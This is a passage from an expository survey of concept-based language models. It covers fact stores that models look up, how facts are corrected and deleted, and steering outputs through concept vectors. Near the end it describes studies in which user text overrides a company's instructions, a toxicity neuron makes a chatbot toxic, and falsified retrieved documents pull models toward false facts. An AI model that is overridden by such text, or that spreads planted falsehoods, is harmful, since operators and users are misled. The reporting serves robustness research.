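CoCoMix needs 21.5 per cent fewer tokens, but it may not save computation, because inserting a vector after every token doubles the number of positions in all later layers. It uses less computation overall only if the computation per token rises by less than about 27 per cent, which is unlikely if the later layers make up more than roughly a quarter of the network. CoCoMix is therefore more useful to someone short of text than to someone short of processors.

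A third design lets the model form its own concepts while it learns to write. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) introduced this design in a system called ConceptLM, whose advantage over its baseline grew as the training texts became longer. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Intern-NCP Team at Shanghai AI Lab and Shanghai Jiao Tong University then scaled it to 8.9 billion parameters and 5.73 trillion tokens.

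In this model, 16 ordinary layers process the tokens, and the model averages the hidden states of each group of four tokens into one vector. Eight more layers predict the vector for the next group. They build it from 32 segments, each a weighted average of 128 learned entries. The model adds the predicted vector to the hidden states of the upcoming tokens, and another 16 layers predict the words. A group of four tokens is often only a phrase, so the model predicts much less far ahead than the Large Concept Model does.

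The new model reached the final training loss of OLMo-3-7B, an ordinary model trained on the same data, after 51.3 per cent of the tokens, but it is also larger. In a fairer test over the first 200 billion tokens, the team compared it with an ordinary model of about the same size. The new model came close to matching that model's loss with 85 per cent of the computation. Predicting concepts therefore saved computation here but did not make the model smaller.

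The benchmark gains also shrank later in training. After the first stage, the model's average score was 2.45 points above OLMo's. After a second stage on more selective data, its lead was 0.59 points, and the model had fallen 3.7 points behind OLMo on the programming test HumanEval.

### Found or designed

In *From Found to Designed*, Shani (2026) argues that researchers should build concepts into language models instead of looking for them afterwards. Shani classifies existing methods by where the concepts come from and the stage at which they enter. The concepts can come from the model's own representations or from resources that people have made, such as knowledge graphs. The table gives some of Shani's examples.

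| Stage | From the model | From human-made resources |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Large Concept Model, CoCoMix, ConceptLM | ERNIE |
| Architecture | Large Concept Model, CB-LLM | Concept layers with human-defined concepts |
| Writing | Grouping tokens into concepts | Reasoning guided by a knowledge graph |
| After the fact | Sparse autoencoders | Checking answers against a knowledge graph |

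The classification shows that CoCoMix and ERNIE intervene at the same stage, although their builders describe them differently. It works less well when a model's concepts don't come from its own representations. The Large Concept Model takes its vectors from SONAR, and CoCoMix takes its concepts from GPT-2. Steerling, which is not in Shani's table, would be just as hard to place, because a language model named most of its known concepts before training.

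Shani also warns that working with units larger than a token is not the same as working with human concepts. Some earlier models grouped tokens only to save computation. There is also no shared benchmark for comparing how stable the designs' concepts are or how well they match human ones.

### What a reader learns from a sentence vector

Barrault and colleagues list easier reading and local editing of long texts among the advantages of their approach, but none of their experiments tests either. Decoding a predicted vector gives a person the sentence that the system is about to output, which shows what the model will write but not why. The vector's 1,024 numbers have no labels to show which concern the bridge and which concern the danger. A person could replace the vector to change what follows, but a user of an ordinary model can do the same by editing the sentence.

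The decoded text can hide a model's uncertainty. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) describes blending the SONAR vectors of two restaurant reviews, one reporting terrible food and slow service, the other excellent food and prompt service. The decoder turned the midpoint into text reporting excellent food and slow service. If a model were uncertain between the two reviews and predicted that midpoint, a reader would see a definite opinion and no sign of the uncertainty.

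Barrault and colleagues also encoded the decoded sentences again to check whether they matched the predicted vectors. For the squared-distance model on short stories, the average distance from the true next sentence rose from 0.177 to 0.237 after re-encoding, so the match was not exact. The distance barely changed for the diffusion models.

One extension of the Large Concept Model predicts an additional vector before each passage, after training on short topic descriptions that Llama had written. Decoding this vector could show a reader a plan that the output doesn't state. Llama rated texts generated with plans 2.82 out of 5 for coherence, compared with 2.74 without them. But the experiment didn't check whether the texts followed their plans, which a reader would need to know before relying on the plans.

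CoCoMix also provides information beyond the words, because it predicts concepts separately from them. When Tack and colleagues strengthened a concept related to website addresses, the model completed a sentence about buying tickets with "Ticketmaster.com". Only a few such examples support the concepts' apparent meanings, and the concepts inherit the weaknesses of the autoencoder that produced them. The model also keeps its ordinary hidden states alongside the concept vectors, so it can use information that no concept shows.

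The Shanghai model's learned entries have no labels, and the model blends them instead of choosing one. Its builders tested whether changing the entries could change the model's factual knowledge. They froze the rest of the network and trained only the entries and the layers that predict them, about 17 million parameters, on questions from the quiz dataset TriviaQA. The share of correct answers rose from 40.3 to 49.5 per cent, compared with 58.3 per cent when they trained the whole model. They attribute the shortfall to facts stored in the feed-forward networks, which training the entries cannot change.

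## Moving facts out of the model into a readable store

A fact store, unlike a list of concepts, has entries for individual facts, which people can correct. Connecting a store to a trained model may not be enough, because the model has already memorised many facts and may repeat its own version. A group at Cornell University therefore trained small models from scratch to look facts up instead of memorising them (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*). They call such a system a Limited Memory Language Model, or LMLM, but the first version of their paper, from 2025, called it a Large Memory Language Model.

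### How an LMLM learns to look facts up

To make training text with lookups in it, Zhao and colleagues first had GPT-4o mark up 1,000 documents, writing each fact about an entity as a triple and inserting a lookup just before the words that state the fact. GPT-4o could see the whole document, so some of its lookups were for facts that nothing in the preceding words suggested. A model that writes from left to right can't learn to make such lookups. To find them, the researchers briefly trained a Llama model with eight billion parameters on the marked-up text, then discarded the 10 per cent of lookups that it predicted worst. They trained a second copy of Llama on the text with the remaining lookups and used it to mark up the full training text, about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The triples from this step became the store.

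The paper's example is the sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769." The annotator puts the triple (Napoleon, Birth Date, August 15, 1769) in the store and inserts a lookup before the date. The training text then contains the date twice, and only one copy counts towards the loss.

| Part of the training text | Counts towards the loss? |
|---|---|
| "Napoleon was born on" | Yes |
| The lookup: a start marker, "Napoleon", "Birth Date" and a marker that requests the value | Yes |
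| The returned value, "August 15, 1769", and an end marker | No |
| The original words, "August 15, 1769." | Yes |

In symbols, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position *t* and $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before it. The mask $m_t$ is 0 for the returned value and the end marker, and 1 everywhere else.

The model still has to predict the date in the original sentence, but it can copy the date from the lookup. Suppose that without a lookup it gives the date a probability of 1 in 10,000. The loss on the date is then about 9.2, and training reduces it by storing the date in the parameters. If the model copies the date with a probability of 0.95, the loss is about 0.05, so memorising the date would barely reduce the loss further. The words "Napoleon" and "Birth Date" do count towards the loss, which teaches the model when to start a lookup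 and which fact to look up.

During generation, the trained model pauses after writing a query for a value. A program turns the query into a vector and finds the most similar triple in the store. If the similarity is at least 0.6, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the program inserts that triple's value and the model continues. Otherwise it inserts the word "unknown", which the model was never trained to handle.

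### What the lookups achieved

The store contained 54.6 million triples. Zhao and colleagues trained four LMLMs, ranging from 124 to 382 million parameters, and trained a matched baseline for each on the same text without lookups. At every size, the LMLM predicted new Wikipedia text better than its baseline. For the largest, perplexity fell from 7.7 to 6.3 when the model made its own lookups.

The table shows how accurately the largest model stated facts.

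| Test | Matched baseline | LMLM | LMLM with its store switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactScore | 14.0 | 31.9 | 12.8 |
| T-REx, exact match | 52.0 | 58.1 | 38.5 |

For FactScore, each model writes 100 short biographies, then a language model splits them into claims and calculates the percentage that Wikipedia supports. The LMLM scored 31.9, close to the 34.0 of LLaMA2-7B, a model about 18 times as large, but well below the 40.3 of LLaMA3.1-8B. The test suits the LMLM because its store comes from Wikipedia, and the researchers also raised the probability of lookups during the test, yet about two-thirds of its claims were still unsupported by Wikipedia. The underlying network's design also mattered. The two LMLMs based on LLaMA2 scored 30.6 and 31.9, while the two based on GPT-2 scored 20.6 and 23.9.

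T-REx consists of sentences with the last word missing, such as one that gives a man's name and birth year and breaks off after "is an Indian". Exact match counts an answer as correct if it appears anywhere in the first five words the model writes. Precision at 1, which requires the first word to be right, barely changed. This result is much weaker than the one for biographies.

The LMLM did worse than the baseline on both tests with its store switched off, so it had probably memorised fewer facts. But it still completed 38.5 per cent of the T-REx sentences. Some of those answers are easy to guess, and others must still be stored in the parameters.

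Zhao and colleagues also checked for damage to general language ability. On five tests of everyday reasoning and language, the LMLM averaged 37.8 per cent and its baseline 37.7. Guessing would have given 30.7, so both models were too weak for the tests to reveal much damage.

### Asking without words

An LMLM can store only facts that fit the pattern of entity, relation and value, and it has to put each query into words. *CO-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a newer model from the Cornell group, removes both restrictions. It replaces the triples with short pieces of text, each stored with a vector used to look it up. When the model reaches a fact, it writes a single marker, and its hidden state at that marker is the query. The program returns the text whose vector is most similar to the query. The entry for Napoleon would still be a date, but other entries can hold facts that are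 harder to express as a triple, such as the purpose of a plan to stop an oil spill.

To train the model, the researchers marked the facts in a text and had a small language model write a question for each, such as "When was Napoleon born?" As in the LMLM, the marked facts don't count towards the language loss. A second loss teaches the hidden state at each fact's marker to match the vector for its question and not the vectors for other questions:

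$$-\log \frac{\exp(f \cdot q/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(f \cdot q_k/\tau)}$$

Here *f* is the vector at the fact's marker, *q* is the vector for its own question, and the sum covers every question $q_k$ in the batch. The constant τ is 0.07, which magnifies small differences in similarity. If the batch has two questions, with similarities of 0.8 for the right one and 0.6 for the wrong one, the right question gets a probability of about 95 per cent and the penalty is 0.06. A matching term pairs each question with its fact. After training, the researchers ran the model over the text once more and saved its hidden state at each marked fact and the fact's wording.

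They trained models with 135 and 360 million parameters on Wikipedia, which gave a store of about 240 million entries. They trained another 360-million-parameter model mainly on 90 billion tokens of educational web text, and adding facts from that text enlarged the store to 2.2 billion entries. For comparison, they rebuilt the LMLM with better annotations and the same training settings. The table shows scores for the 360-million-parameter models trained on Wikipedia.

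| Test | Matched baseline | Rebuilt LMLM | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM with its store switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 7.5 | 15.6 | 31.4 | 6.0 |
| PopQA (little-known entities) | 16.2 | 26.6 | 46.5 | 13.5 |
| SimpleQA Verified (hard factual questions) | 0.3 | 5.6 | 21.2 | 0.7 |
| T-REx | 46.3 | 47.4 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
| FactScore | 10.0 | 22.9 | 34.2 | 18.7 |

Co-LMLM answers questions far better than the rebuilt LMLM, but it ties on T-REx, and the 135-million-parameter version does slightly worse there. On FactScore, Co-LMLM beats the baseline even with the store switched off, so lookups explain only part of the gain.

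The version of Co-LMLM trained on web text scored 21.7 on SimpleQA Verified, about level with GPT-4o mini and above Claude Sonnet 4.5. These scores are weak evidence of the models' relative abilities, because the test measures what a model remembers and Co-LMLM could look the answers up.

The new kind of query makes the model harder to inspect. With the original LMLM, a reader can see that the model looked up Napoleon's birth date. Co-LMLM's query is a vector, so a reader sees only the retrieved text and its source document. Feldman and colleagues also tried a version that writes its queries out as questions, but it was much less accurate, scoring 15.4 on TriviaQA compared with 36.9 for the version with vector queries.

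### Connecting an existing model to an existing graph

Both Cornell systems build their stores from their training text. An organisation that already maintains a knowledge graph may want to use that graph instead, together with a model that already writes well. *KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) presents a method for doing this and applies it to Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using either YAGO, a general knowledge graph with 109 million facts, or PrimeKG, a medical one with about 4 million.

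The adapted model has one new token for each relation in the graph, 99 for YAGO and 18 for PrimeKG, so it can't output a relation that the graph lacks. To find Napoleon's birth date, it writes the token for that relation followed by his name. A program lists ten entities that the name might refer to, and a small language model picks one. The program inserts the value from the graph along with a short description of it. If the graph has several values, as it might for a singer's awards, the program picks one at random.

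GPT-5 mini wrote the training text, about 37,000 paragraphs based on facts from the YAGO graph. The researchers sampled these facts so that every relation appeared between 1,000 and 2,000 times. As in the LMLM, the values returned by lookups don't count towards the loss. The researchers made a tenth of the lookups fail to teach the model to continue from memory when the graph has no answer.

With the graph available, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, improved from 16.4 to 78.6 per cent on PopQA. It did almost as well as the largest, with 8 billion, which improved from 27.3 to 80.6 per cent. The smallest model's FactScore also rose from 22.8 to 53.0, and the largest model's from 26.4 to 57.3.

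The experiment's design makes these gains look larger than the triples alone would justify. PopQA's questions come from Wikidata, which is also YAGO's main source, and Crespin and colleagues replaced ambiguous names in the questions with exact Wikipedia titles. The descriptions, which are short pieces of ordinary text, also contributed much of the gain. Without them, the smallest model scored 56.0 on PopQA but only 24.5 on FactScore, barely above its FactScore result before adaptation. For that model's biographies, the descriptions mattered far more than the triples.

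Crespin and colleagues also report higher scores for KARLA than for the LMLM. But KARLA starts from larger models trained on much more text, and the paper appears to swap two of the LMLM's FactScores.

### Stored facts or whole documents

Retrieval-augmented generation is the more common way to give a model outside facts. A search program finds relevant passages and places them in the prompt, usually without special training. A passage can supply context that a triple leaves out. However, the model keeps everything it memorised and may not use the passage.

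Zhao and colleagues compared the two approaches at 355 million parameters. For document retrieval, they gave OpenAI's GPT-2 four 100-word passages from Wikipedia.

| System | FactScore | T-REx, exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Matched baseline, no lookups | 14.4 | 44.9 |
| GPT-2 with documents | 20.1 | 75.8 |
| LMLM | 23.9 | 58.7 |

In the paper's version of this comparison, the row for a "Standard" model repeats the figures for the off-the-shelf GPT-2, so the baseline scores above come from elsewhere in the paper. The LMLM did better on biographies, while document retrieval did much better on T-REx, where a retrieved passage often contains the missing word. But GPT-2 had trained on different text from the LMLM, so the two systems differ in more than their method of retrieval.

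Feldman and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison, with ordinary and Co-LMLM models of the same size trained on the same web text.

| System | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA Verified | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model with documents | 42.5 | 33.9 | 15.3 | 86.4 |
| Co-LMLM | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 54.5 |
| Co-LMLM with documents | 48.8 | 51.8 | 27.8 | 86.5 |

The store did better on little-known entities and hard questions, while documents did better on quiz questions and T-REx. The documents came from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which may have put them at a disadvantage. Using both gave the best score on every test.

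Crespin and colleagues tested a variant in which the program puts all of an entity's facts from YAGO into the prompt. KARLA beat this by more than 20 points on PopQA. In their results, the prompt method is slightly ahead on FactScore at three of the four model sizes, although they write that KARLA won there too. KARLA made more claims per biography, about 40 compared with about 31.

A model can also learn to search ordinary documents from the start of its training. In *Search From the Start*, Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026) inserted search queries and retrieved text into the training data and, like the Cornell group, left the retrieved text out of the loss. When the systems drew on the same sources, their 400-million-parameter model matched Co-LMLM on average across eight sets of questions. Their 360-million-parameter model averaged slightly below the LMLM, although it scored higher on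 six of the eight sets. With live web search, their models beat both Co-LMLM and the LMLM.

This suggests that much of the gain in accuracy comes from training the model to look things up, whatever form the facts take. The better argument for a store of separate facts is that someone can correct a fact by changing its entry, whereas correcting it in a collection of documents means finding and rewriting every passage that states it.

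### Correcting and deleting a fact

To correct Napoleon's birth date in an LMLM, someone changes the value in its triple, and the next lookup returns the new date.

Crespin and colleagues tested such changes on a large scale. They chose 400 entities in YAGO and gave each one all the facts of another entity of the same type. Paris, for example, might receive London's population, area and location. They then asked 1,072 questions whose answers came from the altered graph. KARLA, built on the four-billion-parameter Qwen3, gave the new answer 96.1 per cent of the time without further training. The same Qwen3 model with the altered facts in its prompt scored 87.3 per cent. The prompt method did worst on the most famous quarter of the entities, where it scored 77.8 per cent and KARLA 95.6. The unadapted model had probably memorised the original facts about these entities most strongly and sometimes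 repeated those facts. Retraining Qwen3 models on the altered facts took hundreds of training steps.

Ponkshe and colleagues found a similar effect with documents. They edited retrieved text to support a false value, such as 1889 instead of 1879 for Einstein's birth year. Models that had learned to search during their original training moved further towards the false value than ordinary models did. This makes them easier to correct, but also more vulnerable to errors or deliberate falsehoods in the source.

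In practice, changing one fact may require editing more than one entry. The LMLM's annotator worded relations freely and produced 8.5 million of them, so Napoleon's birth date might also appear under "Date of Birth" or "Born". Co-LMLM's store has a separate entry for every marked place where the text states the date. YAGO avoids most of this duplication because each entity and relation has a standard form. None of the three papers describes a way to update facts that depend on the changed one, such as Napoleon's age when he became emperor.

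Deletion is harder to test because researchers have to show that the fact is gone from the model as well as the store. The Cornell group used TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions about each of 200 authors, all invented so that a model can't have learned about them before the experiment. The researchers taught their models about all 200, then tried to make the models forget ten of them (5 per cent).

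TOFU tests whether a model has forgotten ten authors by comparing it with a model that never learned about them. A statistical test estimates how likely differences as large as those observed would be if the two models behaved alike, and a probability above 0.05 counts as success. To make the LMLM and Co-LMLM forget, the researchers deleted the ten authors' entries from the store. Both models passed and kept their scores on other questions. Negative preference optimisation, which trains a model away from the answers it should forget, lowered those scores.

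This is good evidence that deletion works for facts that were in the store from the beginning. The researchers had put all of the authors' facts there and kept the returned values out of the loss, so training did little to make the models memorise them. Passing the test also means only that it found no clear difference. A real fact may appear in many places that the annotator missed, and the T-REx results with the store switched off show that some facts remain in the parameters.

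Deleting an entry from KARLA's graph is even less reliable. The model learned to continue from memory after a failed lookup, and deleting the entry leaves that memory unchanged. When every lookup failed, the eight-billion-parameter version scored 27.2 per cent on PopQA, almost the same as the original Qwen3's 27.3. If someone deleted Napoleon's birth date from YAGO, KARLA would probably still give it. The method is therefore better suited to correcting facts than to making a model forget them.

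### How lookups fail

Feldman and colleagues examined 100 of Co-LMLM's answers on PopQA and found 45 errors. In 32 of them, the model queried for the right kind of fact but received the wrong text. In 12, it did not query for the fact it needed. In only one, it received the right answer but did not use it.

Some of the wrong texts came from ambiguous questions. When asked who wrote *Rage*, the model retrieved Bob Woodward, who wrote a book with that title, but the expected answer was Jonathan Kellerman. A question about the director of a film called *The Photo* led to facts about a photography magazine. When asked who wrote the screenplay for *Mary's Ankle*, the model looked up the film's year, genre and director but not its screenwriter.

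Forcing a lookup before every answer corrected 101 wrong answers on the full PopQA test but made 63 correct ones wrong. The model therefore needs to get better at deciding when to look something up, and a simple rule can't fully replace that decision.

Errors also enter when a program builds the store. Feldman and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 check 790 of their annotations, and examined several documents themselves. About 89 per cent of the annotations marked a real fact that the annotator hadn't already marked, but only 76 per cent also had the right boundaries, question and answer. The annotator missed 19 of 723 facts.

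A failed lookup can also mislead someone checking the text. In one of the original LMLM's biographies of the footballer Ko Itakura, the model looked up the year he joined a club. The store returned the club's name, Kawasaki Frontale, and the model then wrote "2013", a year the store had not returned. A reader who noticed only that a lookup came before the year might assume the year came from the store. Before trusting a statement, a reader has to compare the returned value with the words that follow it.

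Zhao and colleagues argue that when a question is outside the store's scope, the lookup fails in a way that a program can detect, whereas ordinary document retrieval lets the model fall back on its memory unnoticed. The failure is easy to record, but unless the program then stops the model, the model can still answer from memory or invent an answer.

### What stays in the parameters

This kind of store holds short answers to separate questions, so skills such as translation and programming stay in the network, as Drexler expected. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that triples about entities cover only some of the facts a model needs.

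General knowledge mostly stays in the parameters too. The instructions for marking up Co-LMLM's text exclude anything an educated adult would know without looking it up, such as that digestion begins in the mouth or that Paris is the capital of France. They also exclude dictionary definitions and anything a reader could work out from common sense. If the model has learned one of these things wrongly, the store may have no entry to correct.

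Long arguments suit a store even less. A store can supply the date of a battle and the size of each army, but an explanation of why one side lost depends on the connections among many such facts. KARLA can't combine several lookups into one query, and Crespin and colleagues leave this to future work.

The model also needs some knowledge to choose its lookups. As Crespin and colleagues point out, it is easy to guess that a city has a population, but much harder to guess which facts to look up about 9-hydroxyrisperidone. The descriptions in KARLA's lookups partly solve this problem by indicating what kind of thing an unfamiliar name refers to.

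## Steering what the model writes through its concepts

In a model with a concept layer, a person can strengthen or weaken a concept while the model writes, without changing the prompt or the parameters. This can steer a text's topic and tone, which, unlike a date, can't be changed by editing an entry in a fact store. The simplest way to adjust a concept is to edit its activation. Ismail and colleagues describe setting it to zero or rescaling it just before the model computes its logits. To strengthen a concept, Steerling now uses a method that starts further down in the network.

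### Adding a concept's vector

Madsen and colleagues scale the concept's learned vector to a length of 1 and add a multiple of it to the hidden state at every position that is still masked. They do this at every layer from a chosen one upwards, so the effect builds up before the hidden state reaches the concept layer. To steer towards several concepts at once, they first add the vectors together.

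Researchers have long steered ordinary models by adding vectors, but they have to estimate each vector from a trained model's hidden states. Steerling's vectors are parameters that the model already uses to make predictions, so there is no estimation error.

The same multiple can have very different effects on different concepts, because some vectors line up with the vocabulary more closely than others. Madsen and colleagues therefore calculate a separate strength γ for each concept:

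$$\gamma = \frac{\tau}{\max_y \,(e_c \cdot W_y)}$$

Here $e_c$ is the concept's scaled vector, $W_y$ is the output row for token *y*, and τ is the target shift, which is the same for every concept. The denominator is the largest amount by which one unit of the vector can raise any token's logit. If the target is 3 and the vector for coffee raises its best-matching token's logit by 0.5 per unit, its strength is 3 / 0.5 = 6. If the vector for landlord law raises its best-matching token's logit by 0.2 per unit, its strength is 3 / 0.2 = 15. Both vectors then raise that logit by 3, which multiplies the token's odds by about 20. The calculation assumes a single addition just before the output. Steerling adds the vector at several layers, and those layers also transform it, so the real shift can differ from the target.

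### Taking a concept away

Madsen and colleagues suppress a concept by adding its vector with a negative strength and also lowering the logits of words that match the concept. Subtracting the concept's effect from every logit would cause a problem, because it would raise the logits that the concept's vector lowers.

This happened with a concept for academic and commercial publishing. Subtraction made publishing words less likely, as intended, but it promoted unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints", whose output rows point away from the concept. The solution is to subtract only positive effects:

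$$\ell_v \rightarrow \ell_v - s \cdot \max(0,\; e_c \cdot W_v)$$

where $\ell_v$ is the logit of token *v* and *s* is the strength of the suppression. The table uses invented numbers and a strength of 4.

| Word | Effect of one unit of the concept | Change with plain subtraction | Change with the corrected rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "publisher" | +0.5 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| "problem" | −0.3 | +1.2 | 0 |

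The correction covers only the change to the logits. The negative addition to the hidden state is not corrected, so it could still make some unrelated words more likely.

### The first test against a prompt

Madsen and colleagues tested steering on a copy of the model saved late in the main training run. They chose 72 concepts at random and had the model continue a fixed opening for 128 tokens. They steered the model in one condition, put the concept's label and description in the prompt in another, and did neither in a third. Mistral-Small, which had also named most of the concepts, gave each text two scores from 0 to 2, one for the presence of the concept and one for fluency and coherence.

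The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is low if either one is low. Averages of 1 and 1 give 1.0, while 2 and 0.5 give 0.8.

| Condition | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Prompted | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |

Steering brought out the concepts more strongly than prompting, but the prompted text was much better written. Most of that gap arose because prompting improved on the model's normal writing, whereas steering made the writing only about 12 per cent worse than normal. Prompting probably helped because a description gives the model something definite to write about, which the fixed opening did not.

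The averages also hide complete failures. About a third of the concepts, mostly those less frequent in the training text, never activated at any strength. Madsen and colleagues attribute both the failures and the loss of quality to training, when the model never encountered an added concept vector.

### Training the model to respond

To fix this, Guide Labs steered the model during the second stage of training. The original labels mark a concept as present somewhere in a chunk, which is too vague for steering, so Guide Labs prepared about 400 million tokens of text in which each token was labelled only with the concepts it expressed. During this steering, the program added a concept's vector at the masked tokens labelled with that concept, and two new losses measured the result.

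The **respond loss** is −log *k*, where *k* is the concept's activation at such a token. An activation of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and an activation of 0.95 gives 0.05. This loss teaches the model to recognise the added vector as the concept.

A high activation is of little use if the concept's vector mainly promotes filler words. The **express loss** therefore adds up the probabilities of words that are unusually common in text about the concept and takes the negative logarithm of the sum. For landlord law, these words might include "tenant", "lease" and "eviction". If their combined probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the loss falls from 1.61 to 0.22. The loss rewards typical vocabulary whether or not the text makes sense, so training also used the usual language loss to keep the writing coherent.

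Madsen and colleagues tested the practice by running the same 10-billion-token training with and without it. Practice raised the combined score from 1.088 to 1.189. Nearly all of the gain came from quality, which rose from 0.989 to 1.139, while the concept score rose only from 1.208 to 1.244. Results on general benchmarks barely changed. This is good evidence that the practice helps, although ordinary training alone also raised the combined score, from 1.020 to 1.088.

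In the full run of 150 billion tokens, Guide Labs put four short practice phases near the start so that they would not interfere with what the model learned later. The finished model scored 1.247 for concepts and 1.064 for quality, or 1.148 combined. That is lower than in the short run with practice. The long stretch of ordinary training may have weakened the effect, but the two runs also used different mixtures of text. Madsen and colleagues do not report what share of this model's concepts fail to activate.

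Steering improved from 1.020 to 1.148, so steering the later model works about as well as prompting the earlier checkpoint, which scored 1.156. These scores can't show which method works better on the later model, because no prompting score is reported for it. That model has learned more and may also follow prompts better, so prompting it could score above 1.156.

An earlier test by Guide Labs doesn't settle the matter either, because it had no prompting condition. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) reports results for 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. Steering raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered quality from 1.633 to 1.371, for a combined score of 0.997.

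### Control in CB-LLM

CB-LLM, which adds a concept layer to an existing model, has far fewer concepts to control when it generates text. Sun and colleagues set the neuron for one category to 100 and the others to zero, then let the model write. A separate classifier judged whether each text belonged to the chosen category, and the table shows the percentage that did for the version based on Llama3-8B. Adversarial training removes concept information from the model's unlabelled layer.

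| Condition | Film reviews | Yelp reviews | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With adversarial training | 82 | 95 | 85 | 76 |
| Without adversarial training | 57 | 69 | 52 | 21 |
| Category chosen at random | 50 | 50 | 25 | 7 |

Versions based on Llama2-13B and Mistral-7B scored between 62 and 93 per cent. Without adversarial training, control was close to random only on the film reviews, though Sun and colleagues describe it that way more generally. Adversarial training clearly improves control but sometimes raises perplexity (lower is better). On film reviews, perplexity roughly doubled, from 59 to 116.

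The comparison leaves out prompting. Sun and colleagues list the ordinary Llama3-8B as having no steerability, although a user could ask it for a sports story. With only 2 to 14 broad categories, a prompt might well work better than steering through concepts.

Sun and colleagues' chatbot also has one neuron for harmless answers and another for toxic ones. Its answers followed the chosen setting 91 per cent of the time. Because the same control can make the chatbot toxic, an operator has to prevent users from accessing it.

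A user can remove an unwanted concept from the CB-LLM classifier by switching off the concept's neuron or deleting its weights in the final layer. For example, the model classified a Yelp review as negative because it complained about the price, although it also praised the lobster tails. After the concept "Overpriced" was removed, the concepts "Amazing flavors" and "Generous portion sizes" outweighed the complaints, and the prediction became positive. About a fifth of the reviews reclassified after this edit did not clearly complain about high prices, so the edit affected more than complaints about price. Sun and colleagues suggest using this method to remove subjective or unfair considerations. They call it "unlearning", but the network below the concept layer remains unchanged and may still represent price.

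### What Clarity's users can do

Guide Labs offers steering through Clarity, a chatbot platform released as an invitation-only research preview in June 2026. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) describes a chat window with a panel of explanations. A user can click on part of an answer to see the concepts behind it and the most similar passages in the training data. A steering button opens a search box where the user can find concepts and choose whether to amplify or suppress each one. Another panel compares the new answer with the original.

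In one example, a user asks about the fauna of Africa and the model answers with land animals. When "Marine Sea Life" is amplified, it answers with fish instead. In a second example, the model describes a computer scientist as a man, and suppressing "Person-Role Nouns" makes the description gender-neutral. One reworded description is no evidence about hiring decisions, though the company concludes from it that people can be more confident in the chatbot's ability to support hiring. The right concept to adjust may also be hard to find, since few people troubled by a gender bias would think to search for "Person-Role Nouns".

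Guide Labs concedes that changing the prompt can often have the same effect as amplifying a concept. It makes a stronger case for suppression, which is meant to work even when a prompt tries to elicit the unwanted text. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports that concept control reduced the share of harmful prompts that produced harmful answers from 80 to 29 per cent. The company says this effect was larger than that of training a different model, LLaMA-8B, on 10,000 corrective examples.

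That test combined suppression with a blunter method, which replaces the model's concept activations with those for the sentence "I cannot help with that." This method could make the model refuse everything if applied to every prompt. The company doesn't report how often harmless requests were blocked, which we would need to know to judge the result. It also says it has only begun to test the method's reliability.

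There is little evidence from outside the company, and none of it concerns Clarity itself. In March 2026 Morishige, an engineer at the IT company Classmethod, tested the publicly released base model on his own machine (*Can You See What's Inside?*, 2026). He gave it an opening about the most important thing to consider when renting an apartment. Without steering, the model wrote about location, schools and transport. With the landlord-law concept at a strength of 2, it wrote about unpaid rent and eviction. At 3 or above, the output broke down into repeated words. He recommends strengths of 1 to 1.5 and found no independent benchmarks at the time.

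Clarity uses a later version of Steerling trained to follow instructions. Guide Labs left the respond and express losses out of that training, and Madsen and colleagues report no steering score for the resulting model.

### When steering offers more than a prompt

For most writing tasks, prompting is a better tool than steering through concepts. A prompt can express any request, including one that matches no concept on Steerling's list, and prompting gave the better combined result in the only direct comparison on Steerling. The model in that comparison had not been trained to follow instructions, which probably put prompting at a disadvantage.

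Steering has a clearer advantage when the person setting a rule doesn't control the whole prompt. A company may want its chatbot to avoid a subject whatever its customers type, but the model receives both the company's instructions and the customers' messages as text, so a message can override the instructions. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with MANCELLE-3B, a model from outside Guide Labs. They trained it from scratch with a separate input for concepts, which the part of the model that writes can read but the text of the conversation can't change.

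When nothing in the prompt opposed the steering, MANCELLE expressed concepts about as strongly as two better-trained models prompted to express them, but its answers were worse overall. The researchers then added text meant to remove the concept from the answer. MANCELLE kept 92 or 88 per cent of its concept score, depending on how they steered it, while the two prompted models kept 26 and 19 per cent.

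Training can also make prompts more robust. Castillo and colleagues trained another model, Pythia, to follow instructions about concepts. Without an attack, it expressed them more strongly than MANCELLE, and it kept 85 per cent of its score in the same test. Under a stronger attack it kept no more than 42 per cent, while MANCELLE kept at least 81. MANCELLE's protection depends on the attacker having access only to the model's input. Attacks that directly changed its internal states weakened its steering about as much as they did in ordinary models.

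This is good evidence that a separate concept input can keep working where a prompt fails, but the result may not apply to Steerling. Steerling adds its concept vectors to the same hidden states that the prompt shapes, so opposing text might cancel them more easily. Guide Labs could check this with a similar test that gives the same rule once as a prompt and once as a suppressed concept.

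## Checking that the concepts mean what their labels say

Steering can show that a concept's vector changes a text. A person who reads an explanation also needs to know that the label is accurate and that the concepts account for most of the output. Madsen and colleagues set out five conditions for a trustworthy explanation:

1. Nativeness: the concept takes part in the computation that produces the output.
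2. Agreement: the explanation correctly predicts what happens to the output when someone changes the concept.
3. Validity: the changes used to test the explanation put the model in states of a kind it met in training.
4. Interpretation: the label accurately describes what the concept encodes.
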